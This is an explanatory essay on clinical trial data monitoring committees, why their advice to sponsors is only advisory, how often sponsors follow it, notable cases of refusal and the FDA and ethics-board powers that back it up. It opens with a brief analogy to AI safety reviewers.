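# Advisory safety recommendations and what makes them binding: clinical trial monitors and AI safety reviewers

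## What is a trial monitoring committee, and why does it only advise?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is running and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Many trials call it a data and safety monitoring board. Its members can see how patients on the new treatment are doing compared with the other patients, which almost nobody else involved in the trial may see. The committee cannot stop the trial. It advises the sponsor, the company or institution that started the trial and is legally responsible for it, and the sponsor decides. By most accounts, sponsors nearly always follow the committee's advice.

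Developers of the most capable AI systems also have safety reviewers, who are people or bodies inside or outside the company that judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Like trial committees, these reviewers mostly advise while company leaders decide, so it is useful to know what gives a trial committee's advice its weight.

### One trial from the inside

A randomized trial assigns patients to groups, or arms, by chance, so any later difference between the arms comes from the treatment or from luck, not from doctors' choices about who gets which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which arm. The Beta-blocker Heart Attack Trial was randomized and double-blind. Between June 1978 and October 1980, its doctors enrolled 3,837 people who had had a heart attack and gave them either the drug propranolol or a placebo,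 to see whether the drug kept more of them alive. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), a British review of monitoring practice, includes the trial among its cases.

Several bodies are involved in a trial like that. The sponsor in this case was a US government agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute; for a new drug it is usually the manufacturer. Investigators are the doctors who enrol and treat the patients. Sponsors often hand the design and running of a trial to a steering committee of investigators, other experts and, usually, a few of their own people. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), must approve the research and can withdraw its approval. A trial at forty hospitals may have forty ethics boards but only one DMC. The regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration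 (FDA), oversees the testing of the drug and decides whether it may go on sale. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is the standard American account of these roles. Usually only the DMC and the statistician who prepares its reports see outcomes split by arm, and even FDA staff generally do not.

Committees keep interim results secret because an inconclusive early difference could sway doctors and end the trial. In August 1991 a committee monitoring a comparison of two AIDS drugs, ddI and ddC, saw that 39 patients on ddC had got worse or died, against 19 on ddI. The members judged the figures inconclusive and recommended continuing the trial. When it ended thirteen months later, the totals were nearly equal, at 152 on ddC and 157 on ddI. According to an account that Grant and colleagues quote, if the August figures had got out, doctors would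 quite likely have decided in favour of ddI and the trial could not have continued.

### From the closed meeting to the sponsor

A DMC meeting usually has two parts. In the open session, the members discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality with the sponsor's representatives and the investigators, with none of the data split by treatment arm. The visitors then leave for the closed session. Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*, say that only the members and their statistician should attend the closed session, regardless of who funds the trial. FDA is a little more permissive. It warns sponsors against attending, but suggests that if they do, the committee should be able to hold a further session alone.

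Afterwards the committee puts its recommendation in writing, and one sentence is enough if it has no concerns. Calis and colleagues recommend sending it to a steering committee or to senior people at the sponsor who have the authority to act, rather than to the team running the trial, whose members often have a stake in the result. The recipients may be told very little else. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a current trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with viral airway infections, in which the DMC tells the steering committee only whether it favours continuing and does not share the interim results. So far it has reported twice, in May 2023 and October 2025, and favoured continuing both times.

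A committee most often advises continuing the trial as designed. It can also ask for changes, such as narrower entry criteria, a lower dose, extra screening or a new warning in the consent form, or recommend pausing enrolment or treatment until a doubt is resolved. It can recommend stopping because the treatment is doing harm, because it is so clearly effective that withholding it would be unjustified, or because the trial has little chance of reaching its goal (futility). In one large trial of hormone therapy in women, the committee had participants warned in the spring of 2000 and again in 2001 about an increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, while treatment continued. In May 2002, when the breast cancer figures also pointed to harm, it recommended stopping the part of the trial that tested estrogen plus progestin.

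Trial planners usually decide in advance how strong the difference between the arms must be, at each look at the data, to justify ending the trial early. This threshold, called a stopping boundary, is stricter than that of an ordinary significance test because every extra look raises the chance of a false positive.

The heart attack trial illustrates why that strictness matters. Its monitoring board had 14 members, seven of them with a full vote, and compared deaths in the two arms about twice a year. The board used a standardized statistic that counts as significant beyond 1.96 if the data are tested only once. The value was 1.68 in May 1979 and 2.24 that October, then stayed between 2.30 and 2.37 for three more reviews. Under the ordinary test, the trial would have stopped in 1979. The board waited until October 1981, when the value reached 2.82 and crossed the stricter boundary. By then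 183 patients on placebo had died (9.5%), against 135 on propranolol (7%). Even then, the members considered side effects, consistency across subgroups, and whether more follow-up would add much information before they recommended stopping. The trial ended nine months early.

The committee doesn't have to follow the boundary, and neither does anyone else. In a British trial of a gel mattress for preventing pressure sores during surgery, the results were outside the boundary at the first look, but the committee wanted a larger trial and recommended continuing. By the second look, the results were back inside it. CARET, an American trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A in 18,314 people at risk of lung cancer from smoking or asbestos, was stopped even though its results hadn't reached the boundary. At the second review, in December 1995, lung cancer was 28% more common among those taking the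 supplements, with a p-value of 0.02, and the boundary required 0.007. But a similar trial had already reported harm, and the monitoring committee and the steering committee both concluded that a good outcome was now very unlikely. The steering committee made the decision to stop, on January 11, 1996.

Monitors and decision-makers agreed in CARET. For cases where they disagree, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a public–private partnership, recommends that the sponsor and the DMC first try to settle the matter between themselves. If they fail, the sponsor decides, then sends its reasons and the committee's written advice to the regulators and ethics boards, who may act on their own reading of the dispute. CTTI also wants the committee's charter, the agreement that sets out its role and procedures, to specify in advance how to manage disagreements. It is hard to know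 whether charters generally do so. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a convenience sample of 13 charters and noted how little is known about what charters contain.

### Where the idea came from

Most early randomized trials had no monitoring committee. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* reports that investigators, funders or steering committees watched the results themselves, that they had no accepted numerical criteria for stopping a trial, and that interim results were often widely known. A few trials had monitoring committees by the early 1960s. In 1967, a group of outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health formally proposed such committees in what became known as the Greenberg Report, which advised the National Heart Institute on running trials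 across many hospitals.

Their reasoning, as FDA recounts it, was that somebody has to watch the data as they come in, for the patients' sake, and that the people who designed a trial and run it may not be able to look at those data objectively. Involving outsiders was meant to get the trial's leaders to deal with problems in an unbiased way. The leaders would still be the ones to act, so the committee's role was advisory from the start.

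Large government-funded trials were the first to use DMCs. Drug companies followed much later, partly because they had begun to run joint trials with agencies that required a DMC, and partly because ethics boards were worried about patients in trials spread over many sites. FDA regulations require a DMC only for emergency research conducted without the usual informed consent. For other trials, FDA lets the sponsor decide whether to set up a DMC to advise it.

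### Why the sponsor keeps the last word

"In almost all cases, a DMC is advisory to the sponsor," FDA wrote in 2006, adding that it would rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. Newer texts also describe the committee as advisory. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for running trials, defines it as a committee that recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial, in the wording reproduced by ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*. The standard took effect in the European Union in July 2025, except for an annex due in January 2027. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft replacement for the agency's existing guidance that is not yet in effect, also keeps the committee's role as one of recommending, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA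 Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

The committee only advises mainly for legal reasons. Under American rules, the sponsor is responsible for the trial, must monitor it, and must report certain serious harms to FDA. A DMC's review of a case does not relieve the sponsor of these duties. If the committee made the decisions, the sponsor would have to answer for other people's choices. The sponsor is also easier for a regulator to hold accountable, because it typically holds the permission to test the drug and could lose it, while the committee's members are part-time experts who hold no such permission.

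Sponsors also know things the committee may not. They have results from other studies of the same drug and know their own plans and resources, and they or their investigators may know that some data are unreliable because they were hard to collect. They can also ask the regulator what stopping early would mean. A trial that ends early because the drug works may leave too little evidence on safety, on how long the benefit lasts or on important subgroups, and FDA urges sponsors to discuss this before the trial begins. The sponsor's extra knowledge is a weaker reason than the legal one for leaving the decision with the sponsor, because the sponsor can share much of that knowledge with the committee in the open session.

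Grant and colleagues quote Korn and Simon, who argued that the DMC should decide on major changes to a trial after hearing from the investigators, rather than only advise. They worried that the organizers may have a conflict of interest, real or apparent, when deciding whether to end their own trial. Much the same worry led to the Greenberg Report. Grant and colleagues call Korn and Simon's view "rather exceptional" and give the usual reply that the committee should only advise the organizers because it does not organize the trial itself.

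The reply explains who is accountable for the trial, but it does not resolve the conflict of interest. Korn and Simon's position is also supported by the need to keep interim results confidential. A sponsor needs to see some of the evidence to judge a recommendation, so an advisory committee that wants a change must show part of the interim results to the people it was keeping them from. If the sponsor then rejects the recommendation, the trial continues with leaders who are no longer blinded to the results. A committee with the power to decide could keep the data to itself. To limit this problem, FDA advises committees to release only the minimum that the sponsor needs for a reasoned decision.

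However, a committee with the power to decide would still depend on the sponsor, which generally picks the members, gives them their brief and pays them. FDA doubts that any DMC is entirely independent. The decision would pass to people the sponsor chose but who don't have the sponsor's legal duties. On balance, the majority has the better case, provided that something other than the committee deals with the conflict of interest.

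Some arrangements fall in between. A DMC can report to the sponsor and the investigators at the same time, so that neither controls what the other is told, or the sponsor and investigators can decide jointly. In Britain the decision often belongs to a steering committee that includes independent members. Protocols can also be unclear about who decides. In *Protocol for a phase I single-centre dose escalation trial*, which describes a cell therapy for children with heart transplants, the DMC "will make the decisions" about continuing, but in the next sentence its recommendations go to the sponsor "for a final decision".

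### What to ask of a backstop

If the committee can only advise, any force its advice has must come from outside it. A backstop is any person, body or rule outside the advisory body that can impose consequences for refusing its advice or make refusal impossible. In medicine, the obvious candidates are the regulator, which can halt a trial, and the ethics boards, which can withdraw their approval. Three questions help tell a strong backstop from a weak one.

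- Who learns of a refusal? A regulator with the power to shut down a trial is no threat to a sponsor whose refusal never reaches it.
- What can they do about it? An investigator who hears that the sponsor has rejected the committee's advice might be able to stop enrolling patients, or might only be able to complain.
- What does it cost the refuser? The price could be a halted trial, a lawsuit or a few days of bad press, and a company with a great deal riding on the product may decide to pay it.

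## How often do sponsors follow the advice, and what happens when they do not?

There appears to be no reliable figure for how often sponsors follow a DMC's advice. The claim that they almost always do rests mainly on a survey from late 2014, in which committee members gave their general impression. The claim is probably right about the most common advice, which is to continue the trial. There is much less evidence on advice to stop. Published work on DMCs seems to contain no documented case of a sponsor refusing advice to stop for harm, but at least one company has openly refused advice to stop for futility.

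### The survey behind the claim

The anonymous online survey ran from October 24 to December 1, 2014. According to the slides from CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), the organizers sent the link to CTTI's members, to people its working group recommended and to LinkedIn groups, and let anyone forward it. They don't know how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown. The 143 respondents were 76 DMC members, 52 people who organize DMCs for sponsors or research institutions, and 15 representatives of the statistical centres that prepare the committees' reports.

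The questionnaire, which CTTI (2021) later posted, has one question about compliance. Respondents chose whether, across all the DMCs they had experience of, the sponsor had accepted the recommendations always, most of the time, sometimes, rarely or never. The published conclusion was that, in members' experience, sponsors almost always accept them, but the slide presenting this finding gives no percentages.

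Percentages would not have helped much, because the answers can't be converted into a rate of compliance. Someone who had seen one refusal in twenty trials would presumably tick "most of the time", and so might someone who had seen sponsors refuse a third of the advice they got. The question also combines all kinds of recommendations, so a request for cleaner data counts the same as advice to end the trial.

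Still, the survey is fair evidence that refusals are uncommon in an ordinary member's experience. Members are among the few people who would know about refusals, and they had little reason to hide them in an anonymous questionnaire. They also reported no pressure from sponsors to reach a particular decision; any they felt came from other members. The organizers then held six focus groups with 42 people. In the group for FDA and ethics board staff, CTTI recorded the slightly weaker view that the sponsor "usually" changes the trial as the committee advises.

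Other research has looked at how committees work more than at what happens to their advice. *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials* (Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues, 2005) surveyed practice in Britain and elsewhere because there was little documented evidence of what DMCs do. A few years later, Patti Tereskerz of the University of Virginia and her colleagues surveyed 267 people, including DMC members, investigators and lay members of ethics boards. The researchers asked whether committees had rules for cases where the sponsor disagreed, but the account in *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations* does not give a figure for how often this happened.

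For *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 DMC members from nine countries, noting that there was still little empirical evidence on DMC deliberations. One interviewee, a statistician, wanted senior people on these committees because they would be making critical decisions on the statistician's behalf. At least some recipients seem to treat a committee's recommendations as decisions, although the law treats them as advice.

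*Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 detailed histories of single trials, including one, about a heart failure study, subtitled "When Reasonable People Disagree". The editors chose the cases largely from their own and their colleagues' experience and invited people involved in each trial to tell its story. The histories are useful for learning how committees reason, but they can't be used to estimate how often sponsors follow advice, because nobody knows which cases were left out.

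A proper estimate would need a list of every recommendation to stop or substantially change a trial, and what the sponsor did in response, gathered from committees or regulators rather than from publications. A modest list would be enough. If researchers found no refusals in a representative sample of 60 recommendations to stop, they could be about 95% confident that sponsors refuse fewer than one in twenty.

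### Why almost any figure would look high

Sponsors usually don't have to change anything to follow the advice. Cytel's *Preserving Trial Integrity After Receiving an Unanticipated IDMC Recommendation* (2023), written by a statistician whose company supports DMCs, says that most recommendations are the expected ones, such as continuing without changes. In CTTI's focus groups, some FDA and ethics board staff thought committees so rarely caused a change in a trial that sponsors might be using them too often.

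The heart attack trial described earlier shows how advice to continue can inflate the rate at which sponsors follow recommendations. Its board let the trial continue after at least five reviews and recommended stopping after the last. If the sponsor had refused that final recommendation, it would still have followed at least 83% of the board's advice, despite rejecting the only recommendation that called for a change. In a trial with more meetings, the same refusal would lower the rate even less. A useful figure would therefore leave out advice to continue unchanged.

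Sponsors and committees also settle many disagreements before anyone could record a refusal. Cytel explains that when a committee gives unexpected advice, the sponsor's designated contact may ask for the results split by treatment arm, the minutes of the closed meeting or a separate statement of the committee's reasons. Committees often prefer to explain their reasoning in a meeting. The people running the trial day to day are not supposed to know about these discussions.

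European regulators encourage this kind of settlement. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) suggests, as a last step, a closed meeting where the committee, outside experts and senior managers from the sponsor who are independent of the trial reach a common decision. The agency worries that investigators who heard two opposing views would be in an impossible position. Some might withdraw from the trial or change which patients they enrol, which would bias the results even if the trial continued.

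These talks can improve the decision, since the sponsor may know something that changes the committee's mind. But they make compliance hard to measure, because nobody knows how often an initial disagreement goes unrecorded. If a committee first wants to stop a trial and then agrees to a lower dose, a survey would count the lower dose as accepted advice and leave out the original disagreement.

The timing varies between companies. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, the data monitoring committee gives its recommendation straight after its closed session, and its chair has 24 hours to sign it so that the company can send it to regulators and ethics boards. The short deadline leaves less room for private bargaining over the wording. *A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees* (Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Novo Nordisk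 employees, describes how the company then handles the recommendation. The trial team normally makes minor changes itself. If the committee recommends ending the trial, or a major change for safety reasons, the company's head of drug safety monitoring immediately asks the committee to explain its concern, and an internal safety committee makes the final decision. Birck and colleagues don't report how often the internal committee has rejected a recommendation.

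Confidentiality keeps the remaining refusals out of public view. DMC members' contracts typically bind them to confidentiality for a long time after the trial, and Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, warn that members who speak out run a significant risk of being sued. One of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined forbids members to announce either their recommendation or the sponsor's final decision. The same charter suggests that the committee may disband if it and the sponsor can't resolve their differences, so members could resign over a refusal and still be unable to say why. Even the charters are hard to obtain, though they contain no patient data. Eckstein and colleagues asked the people behind 27 trials for charters and received five.

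At the 2015 expert meeting, participants said that this secrecy was probably why so little about DMC practice was public. One of them had published an account of a committee's work, but only with the sponsor's permission. A sponsor that had ignored its committee's advice would have little reason to give permission, so such cases are probably underrepresented in published case histories. Some participants feared that regulators would not hear of them either, according to CTTI's summary of the meeting.

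Some refusals should be on record outside the company. The protocol for a trial of chemotherapy around surgery for bowel cancer, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, requires the steering committee to send every DMC report to the ethics board and to tell the board whenever the committee doesn't follow part of the advice. Researchers could count these notices if enough ethics boards receive them.

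The sponsors in any survey have mostly chosen to have a DMC, and a company that didn't want outside advice could often run a trial without one. According to figures presented at the 2015 meeting, 25% of industry-sponsored mid- and late-stage trials between 2007 and 2013 had a DMC, compared with 50% of those with other sponsors.

### Advice to stop for harm

The best-known example of a sponsor following costly advice is Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The trial enrolled about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took the established cholesterol drug atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. By late 2006, 82 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone, and the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial on December 2, 2006, the day it received the recommendation, and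 abandoned the drug. It had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier. Pfizer's shares fell by about a tenth when the stock market reopened on Monday.

Pfizer acted fast and at great expense, but refusing would have gained it very little. A drug that seemed to increase deaths by more than half had almost no chance of approval, and continuing would have meant giving it to thousands of people after the company's own experts had warned that it might kill them. Clear evidence of serious harm usually ruins a drug's commercial prospects, so the sponsor also has a commercial reason to follow the committee's advice. Advice about a smaller or less certain harm, in a drug that might still sell, would better show how much the advice itself influences a sponsor.

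There appear to be no documented cases of a sponsor refusing a recommendation prompted by harm to patients, which fits this pattern. A sponsor that refused would have to justify exposing patients to a danger it knew about, and the committee might go to the regulator. The European Medicines Agency warns sponsors that a committee may see no other choice than to do so if the two sides can't agree. But if a few sponsors had refused and then settled the matter privately, the public record would look the same. Such refusals are probably rare, though nobody has shown that they never happen.

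In 2004, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sponsor of the Women's Health Initiative hormone study, had to decide whether to stop a treatment when the monitoring board was divided. The study's estrogen-plus-progestin part had ended in 2002, but another part was testing estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. After almost seven years, there were about 44 strokes a year per 10,000 women on estrogen, compared with 32 on placebo. Estrogen had no clear effect on heart disease, which was the trial's main question. Some board members wanted to stop the treatment, while others wanted to continue to the planned end, about a year away. NIH stopped it in February 2004 because it considered the extra risk of stroke unacceptable for healthy volunteers, especially when the treatment didn't seem to protect the heart.

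The board had no single position, so NIH's decision neither followed nor refused its advice. NIH sided with the more cautious members, which a sponsor can always do because it needs nobody's agreement to end its own trial. Stopping too early has drawbacks, but it doesn't keep anyone on a harmful treatment, so the refusals that matter most for patients' safety are those that keep a trial going.

### Advice to stop for futility

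A recommendation to stop for futility is easier to dispute because it depends on a forecast. Statisticians often express the forecast as conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far. To calculate it, they have to make an assumption about the results still to come.

A trial's estimated chance of success can depend heavily on what is assumed about the remaining data. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its designers hope for, and the two arms are exactly level halfway through. The chance of a significant result is still about 32% if the treatment works as well as the designers hoped in the second half, but about 0.3% if the arms stay level apart from chance. A committee that puts more trust in the data will want to stop, while a sponsor that still believes in its drug can defend continuing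 even if it accepts all the figures in the report.

Futility decisions are often made early and explained loosely. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* covers 52 trials that ended for futility. In 31 of them, less than 60% of the planned information was available at the last interim analysis, and only three gave conditional power as a basis for stopping. The investigators decided on the committee's advice in 30 trials, the committee itself decided in three, the sponsor in three, and an executive committee in one. The decision-maker was not reported for the other 15. These figures suggest that investigators commonly act on futility advice, but they can't show how often anyone refuses it, because a trial that continued against advice would not be in the sample.

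Trial designers sometimes plan for the possibility that a sponsor will reject advice to stop. They can make a futility boundary non-binding by setting the threshold for declaring success as if the boundary didn't exist. The sponsor can then continue the trial after it crosses the boundary without raising the risk of a false positive. CTTI suggests that charters specify whether such rules are binding.

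Argos Therapeutics, a small American company, continued its ADAPT trial after the committee recommended stopping it for futility in February 2017. The trial had enrolled 462 people with advanced kidney cancer to test an immune therapy, made from each patient's own cells, added to standard drug treatment. In the interim results, median survival was 27.7 months with the therapy and 32.4 months without it. The death rate was about 10% higher in the treated group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Argos announced the recommendation but argued that an immune therapy might need more time to show its effect, and it discussed the data with the FDA before continuing. In April 2018, with more deaths to analyse and still no sign of success, Argos ended the trial. It filed for bankruptcy that November.

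The committee's forecast was right, and Argos's refusal to stop the trial delayed its end by a little over a year. Unlike Pfizer, Argos had a lot to gain from continuing, because the therapy was its leading product and a late benefit was the company's best hope. FDA knew about the refusal and let the trial go on, which was defensible because the interim results gave no firm evidence that the therapy was hurting anyone. But patients in a futile trial go through extra procedures for a treatment that probably won't help them, and they may miss the chance to try something else.

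One case can't show how often sponsors refuse this kind of advice, but it does suggest why they can refuse it openly. Argos could present its refusal to investors as patience with a promising therapy, which no company could do if it continued a trial after a warning that its drug was killing people.

### Disputes over what the sponsor makes public

A DMC may also advise the sponsor to keep interim results secret, and the best-documented case in the literature of a sponsor refusing advice involves this kind of recommendation. The LIGHT trial tested whether the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion was safe for the heart. Fleming and colleagues describe its unusual two-stage design. FDA would consider approving the drug if roughly the first quarter of the data ruled out a doubling of the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. The trial would then continue, with its interim results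 kept secret, until it had recorded 378 of these events, enough to rule out a 40% increase.

The first results favoured the drug, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo. The committee recommended showing them only to regulators and a small team at Orexigen, the drug's maker and the trial's sponsor. FDA approved the drug based on these results, but expressed concern when it learned that more than 100 people, including the company's board of directors, had had access to them. At the committee's second interim analysis, in March 2015, the next batch of data favoured placebo, with 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo. The committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the results confidential. That same day, Orexigen published the favourable early figures in a filing about a patent.

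The trial's steering committee then recommended ending it, and the company agreed. The final count was 119 events on the drug and 124 on placebo, so the apparent protection had almost vanished. The trial had stopped at 64% of its target and its conduct had been irregular, so it could not reliably answer its original question. FDA recognized that the company would need to run a new trial, and the trial's final report said the same. Orexigen faced serious consequences for its breaches of confidentiality, but they came from the steering committee's reaction and FDA's need for an answer, since the DMC had no means of imposing them.

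Committees have also objected to sponsors' public statements in other trials, both commercial and publicly funded. Fleming and colleagues propose that an impartial mediator hear both sides and give an opinion on what the public should be told. They expect sponsors to agree out of concern for their reputation for honest science. That seems optimistic for a company like Orexigen, which had already broken its agreements about these data.

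In 2021, a monitoring board's objection to a sponsor's announcement became public. On March 22, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. This figure was based on 141 cases recorded up to mid-February. The monitoring board had seen more recent data and wrote to the company and to federal health agencies that the announcement relied on outdated figures. In the letter, the board estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74%. Early the next morning, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had set up the board, published a statement about the board's concern and urged the company to correct the record. Two days later, AstraZeneca released an updated result of 76%, based on 190 cases.

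Eckstein and colleagues count this among the high-profile conflicts of the pandemic, but it was a dispute about a press release. AstraZeneca had not refused any advice to stop or change the trial. The correction was also small, at three percentage points. It came faster than in LIGHT because the board's letter also went to a government agency that was prepared to contradict the company in public. The board itself had no more power over AstraZeneca than the LIGHT committee had over Orexigen.

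## What can regulators and ethics boards do to a sponsor that refuses?

Under American law, nobody is responsible for enforcing a DMC's advice. But FDA and the ethics boards can stop a trial that endangers patients, and they can treat the committee's recommendation as evidence of the danger. There appears to be no documented case of a sponsor refusing advice to stop a trial for harm, so a hypothetical case is needed to show how these powers would work.

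Suppose a company is testing a heart failure drug against placebo in 6,000 patients, half in each arm, with death from any cause as the main measure. Halfway to the planned number of deaths, the DMC counts 190 deaths on the drug and 150 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time at a single look. The committee advises stopping. The company's managers see the figures and want to continue because they believe the excess is due to chance, or to a starting dose they could lower.

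### What the company has to report

Part 312 of title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR) sets the American rules for testing unapproved drugs in people. A company tests such a drug under an investigational new drug application (IND), which takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it unless the agency objects. The company must then promptly investigate all safety information it receives. It must warn FDA and every participating investigator of potential serious risks within 15 calendar days. It must report any unexpected death that the drug may have caused to FDA within seven calendar days.

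The 15-day clock starts only when the company determines that the information qualifies. Managers who attribute the harm to chance would have a weak argument for deciding that it doesn't, because the rule requires only evidence suggesting that the drug caused the harm. The rule's examples of such evidence include a comparison in which an event is more frequent in the treated group. According to FDA's 2024 draft guidance, a DMC may need stronger evidence to recommend stopping a trial than a sponsor needs to file a safety report. So by the time a DMC advises stopping for harm, the company probably should already have reported.

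A different provision gives the sponsor a better excuse. When a trial's main measure is death, the sponsor reports deaths in the way the protocol describes and ordinarily leaves them out of the fast reports. This is sensible for single cases, because many people with heart failure die whatever they take, and one more death is little evidence about the drug. The rule makes an exception for deaths that evidence links to the drug, but its example is a death from anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that a doctor can recognize in one patient. Whether the exception also covers 40 extra deaths in a comparison of two arms is open to argument, so the rules may not require a fast report of the most serious finding a DMC can make.

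The company would probably still have to disclose the risk, because another section of Part 312 makes sponsors responsible for ensuring that FDA and all investigators promptly learn of significant new risks. That section has no exemption for deaths that the trial measures as an outcome, but it doesn't set a deadline in days.

FDA's 2006 guidance gives the example of a trial in patients with coronary artery disease, where a rise in heart attacks would show up only when someone compared the arms. If the data monitoring committee reports such a finding to the sponsor and recommends changing the trial, FDA considers that this could amount, "on its face", to a report of serious unexpected harm. The sponsor then has to investigate. If it concludes that the drug was responsible, it must send FDA the finding and the supporting evidence, which could include the committee's report.

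Under the 2024 draft, which keeps this interpretation but words it more strongly, the sponsor "must investigate" the advice as potentially reportable. But the 2006 guidance interprets an older version of the safety reporting rule, which FDA rewrote in 2010. The draft was still not in effect in July 2026, according to its FDA page, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

None of these rules requires the sponsor to report its refusal. It could report the excess deaths with its own explanation and leave out that its DMC had recommended stopping the trial. FDA recommends, but does not require, that sponsors pass on every DMC recommendation about the drug's safety, even when the events behind it aren't serious.

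### When the company has to stop

A sponsor that determines that its drug presents "an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects" must end the trial within five working days. It must also notify FDA, all the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part.

This duty applies only to a company that already agrees with its committee. The managers in the hypothetical case have not reached that conclusion, and the rule does not treat the DMC's conclusion as theirs. They could still be in violation if they privately believed the committee. An internal message conceding that the drug was probably killing people would be evidence that the company had reached the same conclusion and continued anyway.

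The sponsor's managers might prefer a compromise, such as continuing at a lower dose. But a protocol change generally has to go to FDA and the ethics boards, and when a sponsor bases a proposed change on interim results it has seen, FDA will typically ask to see them too. To keep those results to itself, the sponsor would have to continue the trial unchanged, which is the hardest choice to defend.

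### What FDA can do

FDA can get the interim results if it needs them. If the agency asks for more data after a safety report, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to hand it over. FDA officials can also inspect and copy any of the sponsor's records about the trial.

Both the 2006 guidance and the draft say that FDA may ask for the DMC's minutes and interim reports after the trial ends. The delay seems to be FDA's own policy, which helps keep interim results confidential. The regulation that both documents cite allows access "at reasonable times" and doesn't require FDA to wait until the end. In rare, urgent cases FDA may also want to speak to the committee directly, but it would ask the sponsor to arrange the meeting.

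FDA's main power is the clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one that is already running. It can impose a hold if it finds that patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The company's own duty to stop is worded similarly, but with a hold FDA makes the judgment, even if the company disagrees. FDA can also halt a trial when the investigator brochure, the document that summarizes what is known about the drug for the trial's doctors, is misleading or materially incomplete. That ground could apply if the company had kept quiet about the deaths.

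FDA tries to settle the matter with the sponsor before ordering a clinical hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. The director of the FDA division responsible for the drug can order the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. During the hold, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless FDA decides that stopping would be worse for them. The sponsor can correct the problem or ask FDA to reconsider. FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response, but the trial stays suspended until FDA allows it to resume.

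FDA can go further and terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it. The grounds include failing to report serious unexpected harm and omitting required material information. Normally, the agency proposes termination, the sponsor has 30 days to reply, and if FDA rejects the reply, the sponsor has ten days to ask for a hearing. If continuing would pose an immediate and substantial danger to health, FDA must terminate at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

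Whether FDA would use these powers against the invented company is less clear. Forty extra deaths could be chance, and a reviewer might reasonably accept a lower dose and another look at the data after fifty more deaths. FDA has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, which is separate from whether the sponsor should have listened to its committee. This also explains how the agency can have such strong powers and still say it will rarely tell a sponsor what to do with a recommendation. The threat of a hold is credible because FDA can act quickly and without anyone's consent, but there seems to be no public example of the agency imposing one after this kind of refusal.

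### Ethics boards, doctors and patients

An ethics board can act on looser grounds than FDA, without finding that the risk is unreasonable. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* states that a board may suspend or end its approval of research "associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects", or research that breaks the board's own requirements. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the suspension to the investigator, the institution and FDA, so FDA learns of it even if the board stops the trial at only one hospital. eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* gives boards the same power under the separate federal rules for protecting people in research.

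Ethics boards rarely have the information they would need to act on a refusal. They generally see results with the two arms pooled. In the invented trial, a board would see 340 deaths among 6,000 people with heart failure, a rate of 5.7%, which might look ordinary. To learn that more of the deaths were in the drug arm, the board depends on the investigators, who must promptly report unanticipated problems involving risk to patients. The investigators depend on the company to tell them. FDA's draft lists DMC recommendations as an example of the significant new information that boards should receive, but the company can still fail to pass them on to the investigators. The draft also recommends that boards ask at the outset whether a risky trial has a DMC. A board that asks could then make its approval conditional on being told of every recommendation and refusal, and could suspend the trial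 if the company withheld one.

How much of a trial one ethics board can stop depends on how many of the hospitals it oversees. A board that oversees all of them can suspend the whole trial. If forty hospitals each have their own board and one board suspends the trial at its hospital, the other thirty-nine can continue until their own boards or FDA step in.

Investigators are responsible for the safety of the patients in their care, and they may change the research without the board's approval where necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard. An investigator who learned of the excess deaths and believed the DMC could take patients off the drug the same day. If enough investigators did that, the trial would collapse without any order from FDA. The duty to inform investigators may therefore be more of a threat to the company than it looks.

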